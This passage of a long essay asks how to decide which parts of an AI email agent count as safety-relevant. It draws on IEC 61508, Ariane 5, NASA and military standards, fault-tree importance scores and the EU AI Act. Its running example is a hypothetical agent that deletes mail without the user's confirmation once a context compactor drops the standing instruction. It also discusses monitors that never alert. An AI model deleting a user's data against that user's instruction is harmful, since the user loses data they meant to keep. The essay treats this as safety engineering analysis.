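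This answers the objection well in practice, but it relies partly on the causal-role account. Failure rates and independence are facts about what parts do, so the rule uses a causal test to keep the manufacturer from abusing its control of the label. The rule also needs someone to enforce it. Lundteigen notes that independent companies usually certify products under IEC 61508, but a developer that assesses its own agent has no such check.

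### AI inside and outside safety functions

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition, which is still current, as not permitting AI in safety functions. One of her reasons is that training data specify an AI system's behaviour only implicitly, so engineers have no explicit specification to check it against. As a way forward, ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes classifying each use of AI by its relation to a safety function. It was written with industrial equipment in mind, but its usage levels also fit the inbox agent.

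| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example for the inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-relevant system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model in the gate decides whether the user has confirmed |
| A2 | In a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions | A model looks for faults in the gate and reports them |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the gate's code |
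| B2 | Only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A model writes the code for the gate's fault reports |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The agent's own model, or a compactor that uses AI |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated so that it can't affect it | A model picks display colours in a sandbox |

The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The compactor fits this example well, because each instruction it drops can lead to more deletions that the gate has to stop.

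AI at levels C and D has no part in the safety function, and the two levels differ in whether the AI can affect that function. This is a causal question, but the team can't ask it until it has decided what the safety functions are. If nobody designates a function to prevent the agent from emptying a folder, the team can't use the levels to classify parts for that hazard.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. According to the report, no known methods reduce the risk of class III technology enough at any level except D, and deep learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III. A developer who took this seriously would write the approval gate in ordinary code, and would also worry about the agent's model, which is at level C even though it has no safety purpose.

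ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three subjects for the series: AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC closed comments in April 2026 on a draft of the third part, which gives examples.

AI developers also describe their safeguards by what each is meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) groups its example safeguards by whether they guard against malicious users or misaligned models, and suggests ways to test whether they work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring and identity checks, that target a dangerous capability. Neither list mentions context compaction, but the frameworks are mainly about severe harms, so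 this doesn't show that either company ignores compaction elsewhere.

### Someone to answer for the part

Suppose the inbox agent deletes a year of mail because the compactor, the model and the gate all failed at once. The people responsible for each part can truthfully say that the mail would have survived if another part had worked differently. A causal analysis can describe all of this without settling who should have prevented the deletion.

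A stated purpose helps settle who should answer for an accident. The gate's builders agreed to stop unconfirmed deletions, so they owe the user an explanation. They agreed to this before the accident, so nobody is choosing a culprit with hindsight.

IEC 61508 depends heavily on such undertakings. The 1997 draft requires organisations to identify the people and departments responsible for each stage of a safety system's life, and to tell them what their responsibilities are. According to Process Engineering's *Briefing*, the second edition goes further and requires organisations to identify everyone who carries out a defined activity and ensure that they are competent. An organisation that buys a part from someone else still has this duty. *The 61508 Directors Hymn sheet* (2023), from the 61508 Association, an industry group, says company directors cannot subcontract or delegate responsibility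 for managing functional safety.

A defender of causal roles can reply that a company can make someone answerable for any part, whatever its purpose, by appointing an owner for it, as it could for the compactor. But the owner has to know what they are answerable for, which might be only the number of tokens saved. To hold the owner answerable for lost instructions, the company has to require the compactor to preserve them, and that requirement gives the compactor a safety purpose.

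The need for answerability is probably the best point in favour of the design-purpose account. But it applies only after someone has noticed that the compactor can cause harm, which takes a causal analysis. It is therefore a good reason to give every safety-relevant part a stated safety purpose, but a much weaker reason to examine only the parts that already have one.

The argument also assumes that people know what each part is for. Developers often don't record their reasons, and a part can have conflicting purposes. IEC deals with missing records by requiring documents that teams review, approve and keep up to date. A team that inherits an undocumented part can also decide why it is keeping it, and if the reason is safety, the part counts as safety-relevant on the design-purpose account.

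Conflicts between purposes are harder to resolve. If one system performs several safety functions, IEC applies the strictest reliability requirement to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. That rule doesn't cover trade-offs between safety and cost. The inbox agent's team could rank the compactor's purposes by requiring it to copy standing instructions word for word and letting it shorten only the rest. But someone needs the authority to impose that ranking, and a scaffold built from other people's code may have nobody with that authority.

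### Three monitors

One hazard is that the inbox agent empties the mailbox over an afternoon. Three copies of the agent each have a monitor installed to report suspicious deletions early enough for the user to step in. The working monitor does this. The silent monitor runs but never raises an alert, whatever the agent does. The disconnected monitor would raise alerts, but nobody has connected it to the record of the agent's actions.

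Suppose the agent empties the mailbox in one of every 1,000 sessions without a monitor, and in one of every 20,000 with a working monitor.

| Monitor | Sessions in which the agent empties the mailbox | Actual reduction | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times | 20 times |
| Silent | 1 in 1,000 | None | 20 times |
| Disconnected | 1 in 1,000 | None | 20 times |

On the design-purpose account, all three monitors are safety-relevant, and the silent and disconnected ones are defective because they don't do what someone installed them to do. A causal-role test that counted only actual contributions would group those two with the display formatter, so the team would stop examining them just when they needed repair.

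IEC's definitions give the same result as the design-purpose account. In the draft of the standard's fourth part, IEC (1997) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform a required function, and a failure as the loss of that ability. A monitor that never worked can't have failed in this sense, but it can have a fault. IEC gives design faults as an example of a fault without an earlier failure. Hearts that never pumped are a problem for the selected-effects theory, but engineers can easily classify a monitor that never worked, because they wrote the requirement before they built it.

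A working monitor is also silent when nothing suspicious happens, so silence alone doesn't show that a monitor is broken. Engineers call a hidden fault like this a dangerous undetected failure and test for it regularly. The monitor's owner could stage a suspicious deletion in a test mailbox and check for an alert. If a device develops such failures at a rate of λ per hour and someone tests it every τ hours, it will be broken for roughly λτ/2 of the time, provided λτ is small. With one failure per 100,000 hours on average, that is about 4.4% of the time with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly ones. A monitor that has never worked is broken the whole time until someone tests it.

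Operators sometimes deliberately disconnect a safety function, for example during repairs. According to Lundteigen, they must then keep track of it and make sure other measures compensate for its absence. This practice makes sense only if the function still counts as safety-relevant while it is disconnected.

### Actual and expected contributions

The causal-role account can classify parts by what would happen if their behaviour changed, rather than by their present effects. If the silent monitor started raising alerts, the agent would empty the mailbox far less often, so the monitor counts as safety-relevant. The disconnected monitor is a harder case, because changing its behaviour would have no effect until someone connected it.

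A defender of causal roles can include a broken monitor by comparing actual with expected contributions. Let *r*₀ be the rate of the hazard without the part, *r* the rate with the part as it is, and *r*\* the rate if the part worked as expected. The actual contribution is *r*₀/*r* and the expected contribution is *r*₀/*r*\*. A part is safety-relevant if either contribution is far from 1, and defective if it reduces the hazard much less than expected. Both broken monitors have an actual contribution of 1 and an expected contribution of 20.

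Engineers already make this comparison. In Lundteigen's example, a safety function has to act once a year and may fail at most once in every 200 times. It therefore reduces accidents from one a year to at most one in 200 years, a risk reduction factor of 200. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and for functions that rarely have to act, SIL 2 covers factors from 100 to 1,000. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) tells managers that without a SIL 2 safeguard, the risk of a fatal accident is more than 100 times the tolerable target.

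The causal-role account needs a source for this expectation. If the source is a requirement that someone wrote for the monitor, the account is relying on design purpose. The expectation could instead come from what similar monitors usually achieve, but a new kind of monitor has no record, and if most monitors of some type were useless, a useless one would meet expectations. If the expectation is based on the most a part could contribute if someone rearranged the system, almost everything would be safety-relevant, since an engineer could rewire the display formatter to flash a warning at every deletion.

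So the defender of causal roles probably needs requirements to explain why the disconnected monitor is defective. This doesn't refute the account, because someone could use causal analysis to decide which parts to examine and requirements to decide which of them are broken. The silent monitor may even count as safety-relevant without any requirement. If the user trusts it and stops checking her mailbox, she is worse off than with no monitor, so the monitor actually contributes to the hazard.

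### Safeguards that do little

Keeping broken monitors on the list can misdirect a team's work. A team could spend weeks maintaining a monitor that prevents one lost message a year, because someone labelled it a safeguard, and neglect a compactor that drops instructions every day.

IEC 61508 limits this waste by requiring a safeguard to make a substantial difference to risk. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?*, which reproduces IEC's own explanation, calls a system safety-related only if a failure of its safety functions would significantly increase the risk. The standard generally doesn't apply to safety functions that need to reduce risk by less than a factor of ten, which fall below the lowest safety integrity level (SIL).

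Engineers also keep checking whether a safeguard meets its target. They record failures during operation, recalculate its reliability, and test it more often or replace it if it falls short. Lundteigen points out that more frequent testing compensates for poor reliability but doesn't fix it. A defender of classifying by design purpose can accept this and add that a team should formally retire a safeguard it can't repair, so that nobody keeps relying on it.

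These checks improve the labelled safeguards, but they don't find dangerous parts that have no label. Omron's *What Systems Does IEC 61508 Cover?* explains that IEC 61508 leaves some dangers, such as electric shocks from the safety equipment itself, to other standards. An agent developer with only a list of safeguards may have no second standard to cover the dangers outside that list. The developer could bring every monitor up to its target and still never test what the compactor leaves out.

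## The case for classifying by causal role

On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The official investigation report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the failure to a calculation that no longer had any purpose.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, one active and one back-up, which measured the rocket's orientation and movements. Both ran the same software. Part of it aligned the sensors before launch by finding the direction of gravity and true north, and it assumed that the rocket was standing still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. Engineers had wanted this on Ariane 4 so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it without repeating the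 alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the team kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment software in the back-up system tried to convert a number related to this velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number exceeded the maximum of 32,767, and the system's computer shut down. The active system failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up.

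The alignment calculation had no purpose in flight, so the design-purpose account gives no reason to examine what it did then. On the causal-role account it was safety-relevant, because it could shut down both reference systems. The Board took the causal view, writing that engineers must identify critical software "at a very detailed level", where critical software meant software whose failure would put the mission at risk. It also recommended that the programme reconsider its definition of critical components to take software failures into account.

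The shutdown mechanism that turned an arithmetic error into a disaster did have a protective purpose. Ariane's designers worried mainly about random hardware faults, so they specified that a reference system should shut down after any error and let the back-up take over. That makes sense if one unit has a broken chip. On flight 501, both units had working hardware but the same software fault, so the mechanism shut down both.

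Still, the case only partly supports classifying by causal role, because the engineers did ask what the code could do and got the wrong answer. They found seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was false for the variable whose conversion failed, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. A defender of design purpose can add that everyone already regarded the reference system as critical equipment, so under either account it should have had a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data, which the Board concluded would have exposed the fault. The causal-role account adds a reason to look for code that serves no purpose inside equipment already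 classified as critical.

### Definitions based on hazards

Some safety standards define critical software by its relation to hazards. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it meets at least one of five criteria:

- It causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event.
- It controls or mitigates such a condition or event.
- It controls safety-critical functions.
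- It limits the damage if a hazardous event occurs.
- It detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action.

If we treat an unconfirmed deletion as the hazardous event, the compactor meets the first criterion and the approval gate meets the second. The monitor doesn't meet the last criterion, because it reports deletions but doesn't correct them. NASA also requires teams to trace each classification to a hazard analysis, so a developer can't decide the compactor's classification by calling it a cost-saving feature.

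The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, also starts from hazards but grades them by severity. An item is safety-critical if, according to analysis, it could contribute to a hazard with catastrophic or critical consequences, or if a team may install it to mitigate such a hazard. These consequences include a death, a permanent disability and a loss of at least $1 million. An item whose worst consequence is milder is only "safety-related", a term that IEC 61508 uses differently. A lost mailbox would probably cost less than $100,000, which falls in the lowest of the four severity levels, so the compactor would be safety-related however often it dropped an instruction. NASA's five criteria include no severity scale, although its general definition of "safety-critical" mentions severe injury, major damage and mission failure.

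The standards also differ on safeguards that don't work. A monitor that never raises an alert doesn't mitigate any hazard, so on a strict reading it fails NASA's criteria. It could still qualify under the military standard because a team installed it to mitigate a hazard, which is close to a test of design purpose. An amended edition of the military standard came out in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

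### The account stated exactly

"Causes or contributes to" is vague about how much a part has to contribute. A more exact version of the causal-role account uses probabilities. A part *x* is safety-relevant to a hazard *H* in an architecture *A* if and only if there is some behaviour *b*, within a stated range *R*, for which

*P*(*H* if *x* does *b*) and *P*(*H* if *x* behaves normally)

differ by more than a threshold *θ*, with the rest of *A* unchanged.

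The word "if" refers to an intervention, in which someone makes the part behave that way. It isn't enough to compare sessions where the compactor happened to drop the instruction with sessions where it didn't. Long sessions have more compaction and more deletions, so dropped instructions and deletions would be correlated even if the compactor were harmless.

To apply the definition, a team has to decide, among other things, how much of the setting to include in the architecture. The alignment software was nearly the same on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, but it was irrelevant to safety on Ariane 4 because, on that rocket's trajectory, the variable that caused the Ariane 5 failure couldn't reach its limit during the 40 seconds that mattered. For the inbox agent, the setting includes the length of users' sessions, because compaction happens only when a session fills the context window.

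The range *R* determines which deviations count. It might be narrow and include only faults that engineers have seen before, or wide enough to include anything the part could do after an attacker had rewritten it. Ariane's engineers chose too narrow a range for one variable.

A causal test must also specify whether to count changes that lower the probability of harm or only those that raise it. If a power cut stops the inbox agent, the probability of an unconfirmed deletion falls to zero. So if decreases count, every part the agent needs in order to run is safety-relevant, including the power supply. But if only increases count, a monitor that is already broken is not safety-relevant, because the only change that would affect the probability is a repair, which would lower it. A sensible compromise is to compare the part's best and worst behaviour within the range, while requiring the agent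 to keep doing its work.

Finally, a team can change parts one at a time or in groups. Suppose the agent had two approval gates and each blocked every unconfirmed deletion. Disabling either gate alone would make no difference, so a team that tested one part at a time would find neither gate safety-relevant, although disabling both would leave the mailbox unprotected. Similarly, someone who examined the two reference systems in the Ariane case one at a time would have found that each had a back-up. But their software counts as a single part here, because one mistake in it affected both systems.

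### Staying safe and causing harm

Cummins's theory of function can apply to more than one capacity of the same system. One capacity of the inbox agent is leaving unconfirmed messages alone. The gate contributes to this capacity by blocking deletions, and the standing instruction contributes because the model usually follows it. The compactor also contributes when it copies the instruction into its summary.

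Ariane 5's corresponding capacity was the ability to hold its course. An explanation of that capacity would include the sensors, the main computer and the nozzles, but not the alignment calculation, which contributed nothing after lift-off. So if "safety-relevant" meant "contributes to the capacity to stay safe", a list of safety-relevant parts would omit the calculation that destroyed the rocket.

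If the alignment software contributed to safety by not crashing the computer on any earlier flight, then the display formatter contributes to the safety of the mail by not deleting any. Every part would contribute by doing no harm, so the term would not distinguish one part from another. It is better to analyse the capacity to cause harm separately from contributions to safety, as Cummins's definition allows. The alignment calculation belongs in an explanation of how Ariane 5 could lose its guidance. The probabilistic definition covers parts that contribute to safety as well as parts that can cause harm, since it counts any large enough change in the probability of the hazard.

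The distinction still affects what a team should do with a part once it is on the list. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight doesn't need. A team can remove a part that can only do harm, but it has to keep the gate and make it more reliable. Removing the compactor would end the loss of instructions, but long sessions would then outgrow the context window.

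### Fault trees

The inbox agent deletes an unconfirmed message only when more than one thing goes wrong, so a team needs a way to describe how failures combine. Engineers often use a fault tree, a method that Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) set out for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes with OR if any one of them would be enough, and with AND if all of them must occur together. The finished tree includes only faults that lead to the top event and that the analyst considers realistic.

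For the inbox agent, the top event *H* is an unconfirmed deletion. The basic events are:

- *C*: the compactor drops the standing instruction.
- *M*: the model ignores an instruction that it can see.
- *G*: the approval gate fails to stop the deletion.

In this example, the model always proposes the deletion if the instruction is missing. The tree is then

*H* = *G* AND (*C* OR *M*),

which is the same as

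*H* = (*G* AND *C*) OR (*G* AND *M*).

The second form shows the two minimal cut sets, {*G*, *C*} and {*G*, *M*}. A cut set is a combination of failures that causes the top event, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. An unconfirmed deletion therefore requires at least two failures, one of which must be the gate's.

Before it has any numbers, a team can use the cut sets as a rough causal test and count a part as safety-relevant if its failure appears in at least one of them. The compactor, the model and the gate meet this test, while the monitor, the display formatter and the email tool don't. The agent couldn't delete anything without the email tool, but a tool that deletes the message it is told to delete hasn't failed. The email tool would count if the analyst added a fault in which it deletes the wrong message.

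Cut sets also include both of the two perfect gates, even though disabling either one alone would change nothing. With the second gate, the minimal cut sets become {*G*₁, *G*₂, *C*} and {*G*₁, *G*₂, *M*}.

### Scoring the inbox agent

Suppose that in a long session the compactor drops the instruction with probability 0.3, the model ignores a visible instruction with probability 0.01, and the gate fails with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the three failures are independent.

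The model proposes an unconfirmed deletion if the instruction is missing, or if it is present and the model ignores it. The probability of this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307. The gate then has to fail as well, so the probability of harm is

*Q* = 0.05 × 0.307 = 0.01535,

or about 154 sessions in every 10,000.

Importance measures divide the credit and blame among the parts. Let *Q*₁ be the probability of the hazard if the part is certain to fail, and *Q*₀ the probability if it is certain to work. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines several measures, including these:

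- Birnbaum importance is *Q*₁ − *Q*₀, the difference between a failed part and a perfect one.
- Risk achievement worth is *Q*₁/*Q*, the factor by which the hazard becomes more likely if the part fails. A value of 1 means that the failure has no effect.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the part's failure has occurred, given that the hazard has occurred.

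For the compactor, *Q*₁ is 0.05, because the model then always proposes the deletion and only the gate can stop it. *Q*₀ is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The compactor's Birnbaum importance is therefore 0.0495, and its risk achievement worth is 0.05/0.01535, or 3.26. The cut set {*G*, *C*} has probability 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so the Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.015/0.01535, or 0.977.

| Part | Chance of failure | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
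|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactor | 0.3 | 0.0495 | 0.977 | 3.26 |
| Model | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 3.26 |
| Approval gate | 0.05 | 0.307 | 1 | 20 |
| Monitor | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Fussell-Vesely scores add up to more than 1 because the gate belongs to both cut sets, and because the compactor and the model sometimes fail in the same session. Rausand warns that writers don't always define these measures consistently. A related measure, criticality importance, counts only system failures that would not have happened if the part had worked. It is 0.967 for the compactor and 0.023 for the model.

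The compactor and the model have the same risk achievement worth because, if either were certain to fail, only the gate would be left to prevent harm. The compactor's Fussell-Vesely score is 30 times the model's because the compactor fails 30 times as often. Fussell-Vesely importance shows which parts contribute most to the present harm and should be repaired first. Risk achievement worth shows how much worse things would get if a part deteriorated, so parts that score high on it should not be changed without a new test. A team that kept only parts with a Fussell-Vesely score above 0.05 would drop the model from its list, and might then switch to a cheaper model that ignored instructions much more often.

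The scores also help to set priorities. Suppose the developer wants to claim fewer than one unconfirmed deletion in 10,000 sessions. If the team works only on the gate, it must cut the gate's failure rate from one in 20 to less than one in about 3,000. If it first makes the compactor preserve every standing instruction, the rate of unconfirmed deletions falls to 5 in 10,000 sessions, and the team can then meet the target with a gate that fails less than once in 100 times. Someone working from a list of purpose-built safeguards would improve the gate and the monitor, but the monitor can't reduce this hazard.

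When the compactor drops a sentence from a summary, the omission does no damage until something else goes wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that combinations of frequent, nearly harmless events are often worse for safety than rare single events with severe consequences.

### Changing the hazard or the architecture

All these scores depend on the choice of hazard. If the hazard is that the agent forwards private mail to a stranger, the approval gate scores 0 and 1, like the monitor in the table, because it checks only deletions. If the hazard is that the agent empties the mailbox over an afternoon, a working monitor has a risk achievement worth of 20 when it cuts the rate from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000, as in the earlier example.

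A silent monitor has a risk achievement worth of 1 for that hazard, because it has already failed and failing again wouldn't increase the risk. Its Birnbaum importance is 0.00095, the same as the working monitor's, because this measure compares a failed part with a perfect one and ignores the part's present condition. A defender of causal roles who wants to keep broken safeguards on the list should therefore prefer Birnbaum importance. The team would still need to say what a perfect monitor does, which again raises the question of where that standard comes from.

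The architecture matters as much as the hazard, though some importance measures do not reflect this. If the team removes the gate, the probability of harm rises from 0.01535 to 0.307, but the compactor's Fussell-Vesely importance stays at 0.977 and its risk achievement worth stays at 3.26. Both measures are ratios, and removing the gate increases the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The compactor's Birnbaum importance is a difference, so it rises from 0.0495 to 0.99.

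So it matters whether the threshold *θ* applies to a difference or a ratio. With a threshold of 0.1 on the difference, the compactor is safety-relevant only if there is no gate. If the test is whether the part's failure would at least double the hazard, the compactor is safety-relevant with or without a gate. A difference seems better for deciding whether a part matters at all, because doubling a one-in-a-billion risk may not be worth examining. But with a good enough gate, the compactor no longer counts as safety-relevant, and if another team later reuses it in an agent without a gate, nobody will have examined it. Ariane 5's engineers similarly inherited the alignment software from a rocket on which it was harmless. A team that classifies parts by causal role therefore has to state which architecture the classification applies to, and repeat the analysis when the architecture changes.

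The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the gate reads the summarised history, so its failures depend on the compactor's. If the gate fails half the time when the compactor has dropped the instruction, and 5% of the time otherwise, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.15035. That is almost ten times the original figure, though each part is as likely as before to make the first mistake. Analysts can include a dependence like this in the tree if they know about it, but defenders of the system-level view argue that the most important interactions are ones nobody can list or measure in advance.

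### Does everything become safety-relevant?

Almost every part of a working system affects what it does. The electricity supply, the mail provider's servers and the programming language of the scaffold all affect whether the inbox agent deletes a message. If any effect were enough to make a part safety-relevant, the causal-role account would include every part, and the list would no longer help a team decide where to spend its time. This is probably the most common worry about causal definitions. Fault trees have the same problem on a smaller scale, since some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe software that deals with this by ignoring cut sets below a cutoff, such as a probability of 10⁻¹².

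Defenders of causal roles can reply that the threshold *θ* keeps the list short. Similarly, the glossary of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reserves the term *Safety-significant* for things whose impact on safety exceeds a predetermined criterion. This reply depends on parts contributing unevenly, since otherwise a small change in the threshold would add or remove dozens of parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. The importance scores also tended to fall into groups that differed by orders of magnitude. With gaps that wide, most reasonable thresholds select the same parts, and rough estimates are good enough. For example, if the inbox agent's model ignored instructions twice as often as the team thought, its Fussell-Vesely importance would rise from 0.033 to 0.064,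 still far below the compactor's 0.955.

The evidence comes mainly from aerospace and nuclear systems, and contributions to risk may not be so concentrated in agent systems. Even if they are, the threshold can leave out parts that matter together. Suppose 100 minor parts each add 0.0001 to the probability of harm and the threshold is 0.001. None qualifies, but together they add 0.01, about two-thirds of the inbox agent's total risk in the original example. A team could avoid this by classifying parts as safety-relevant in order of importance until the remaining parts together add less than the threshold.

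A threshold doesn't help if the range of deviations has no limit. The display formatter can't delete mail by choosing the wrong font. But if it runs with the scaffold's permissions and an attacker replaces its code, it can delete the whole mailbox, and so can any other part with the same permissions. One response is to call all these parts safety-relevant to attacks and say that the team should remove permissions they don't need. This seems to me to be good design advice, but it doesn't seem to work as a definition of safety relevance.

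After that change, an attacker who took over the formatter could corrupt the display but not delete the mail, so the formatter would no longer count as safety-relevant for this hazard.

### Where the probabilities come from

The military standard rejects scoring software by its probability of failure. According to the Department of Defense, that probability is difficult to determine for a single software function and can't come from historical data, because most software is specific to one application. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board similarly noted that software doesn't fail in the way a mechanical system does. The alignment code failed because of Ariane 5's trajectory, not wear. It would have failed on that trajectory every time, though it never failed on Ariane 4's.

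An agent's failure rate is a little easier to measure, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and a team can run it thousands of times. About 10,000 test sessions would estimate a 1% failure rate to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. But the estimate applies only to sessions like those tested. Ariane's engineers made this mistake when they relied on experience from a different trajectory.

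The Department of Defense instead combines the severity of the possible harm with the amount of control the software has. Its five control categories run from autonomous software, which can cause harm before anyone can intervene, to software with no safety impact. The category and severity together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. For example, a wrong deletion by an agent that manages hospital records could leave a patient with a permanent partial disability. If an independent gate could block the deletion in time, the agent's model would probably be in the second category, and the team would have to analyse its requirements, architecture and design and test it in depth. Without the gate, the model would move to the first category, and the team would also have to analyse the code.

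This method needs no failure rates, but a reviewer using it can easily underrate the compactor, which issues no commands and controls nothing directly. A hurried reviewer might put it in the lowest category, where the standard requires no safety analysis. But that category excludes software that transports safety-significant data, which includes an instruction such as "do not delete until I confirm".

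## Rules that use both tests: European AI law and nuclear regulation

A rule can count a part as safety-relevant if it has a safety purpose or if its failure would be dangerous. This covers the inbox agent's compactor, which was not built as a safeguard, as well as a monitor that has never raised an alert and so might be missing from a list based on actual contributions. The European Union's AI Act uses a test of this kind to decide which AI systems inside products need the strictest checks. In 2026, EU lawmakers rewrote the test after a dispute over whether it covered too many tools built only for efficiency.

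These rules apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys, cars, medical devices and gas appliances, so they would not normally cover an email agent. They are useful here because the people who drafted and debated them had to state exactly how to treat a part that was not built for safety but can hurt someone.

### The AI Act's definition

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements. High-risk status brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

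The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14). The definition now has four elements:

- **Subject:** it covers a component of a product or of an AI system.
- **Purpose route:** the component qualifies if it "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system".
- **Failure route:** it also qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".
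- **Meaning of "safety function":** a component has one if its "intended purpose" is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

Either route is enough, because they are joined by "or". The original Act already had both routes but did not define "safety function", and the 2026 amendment added the last element. Before that, someone could have argued that a component had a safety function because of what it did in practice. Recital 7, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, rules out this argument by making the safety function an intended purpose determined by the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market).

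The EU sense of "safety function" is narrower than the design-purpose account, which also counts parts that someone kept for safety. If investigators kept the inbox agent's response cache because they had come to rely on it, that would not give it a safety function in the EU sense unless the provider adopted their purpose.

The amendment also added two paragraphs to Article 6, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces their official text. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of six kinds of task: helping users, optimising performance, making a service more efficient, automating work, adding convenience and controlling quality. Under Article 6(1b), an excluded system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

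Let *P* mean that a component has a safety purpose and *F* that its failure is dangerous. Article 3(14) includes every component that is *P* or *F*. Article 6(1a) removes some efficiency tools, none of which are *P*, and Article 6(1b) restores those that are *F*. If *F* means the same thing throughout, the combined result is still *P* or *F*. Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) therefore change the outcome only where the wording of the provisions differs.

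### Where the wording differs

Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI system saves energy in an unattended pressure vessel, and a failure of the system could burst the vessel but couldn't hurt anyone. The system is a safety component under Article 3(14) because its failure endangers property. But a provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it as an efficiency tool and that Article 6(1b) doesn't reverse the exclusion, because nobody's health or safety is at risk.

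A regulator could reply that Article 3(14) treats damage to property as a safety matter. Saving energy in a way that could burst the vessel would then not be a "non-safety related aspect", and Article 6(1a) would not exclude the system. This seems the better reading, since the provider's reading gives the words "or property" no effect for any efficiency tool. The mismatch may be a drafting accident. During the negotiations, VDMA, the German machinery industry association, proposed a version of the definition that mentioned only persons. Lost mail injures no one, so if the European wording were applied to the inbox agent by analogy, the compactor's status would depend on whether damage to property counts as a safety matter.

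The provisions also differ on how likely the danger has to be. Article 3(14) refers to a failure that "endangers" people, and Article 6(1b) to one that "would endanger" them. In the earlier example, when the compactor drops "do not delete until I confirm", the approval gate still stops the deletion 95% of the time. On a strict reading of "would", a failure that usually does no damage might not count. But if endangering the mail means making its loss more likely, the compactor clearly qualifies, because the chance of an unconfirmed deletion is 5 in 10,000 sessions if the compactor always works and 500 in 10,000 if it always fails.

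Recital 7 concerns systems *intended* solely for functions such as convenience, while Article 6(1a) concerns systems *used* solely for them. If a factory buys a camera system for quality control and also uses it to spot people standing too close to a machine, the provider's intention hasn't changed, but Article 6(1a) doesn't exclude the system because quality control is no longer its only use. The system would still need to qualify by its purpose or by the danger of its failure.

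The phrase "non-safety related aspects" applies to the whole list in the article, but only to quality control in the recital. Under the article, then, only the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation fall outside the definition. A provider who read only the recital could conclude that performance optimisation is never a safety function. That would usually be true, but a component used for it could still meet the definition because of the effects of its failure. The recital doesn't discuss this second route. It introduces its explanation of "safety function" with "First" but makes no second point.

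### The Commission's examples

A table in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) compares the purpose and failure routes. The purpose route is "intent based", and its evidence is what the provider writes in instructions, technical documentation and promotional materials. The failure route is "consequences and risk based", and its evidence is the system's architecture, its failure modes and their effects. The Commission rates the provider's control over the result as high for the purpose route and lower for the failure route.

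The Commission then works through examples, some of which also appear on its own web page, the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. Six of them show how the routes combine:

| AI system | Intended purpose | Possible result of failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Preventing injury | The robot hits someone | Yes, by purpose |
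| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion, if the design allows it | Yes, by failure, if the design allows it |
| Heating scheduler that learns a household's habits | Saving energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Lift system for door timing and obstacle detection | Efficient operation | The door injures someone | Yes, by failure |
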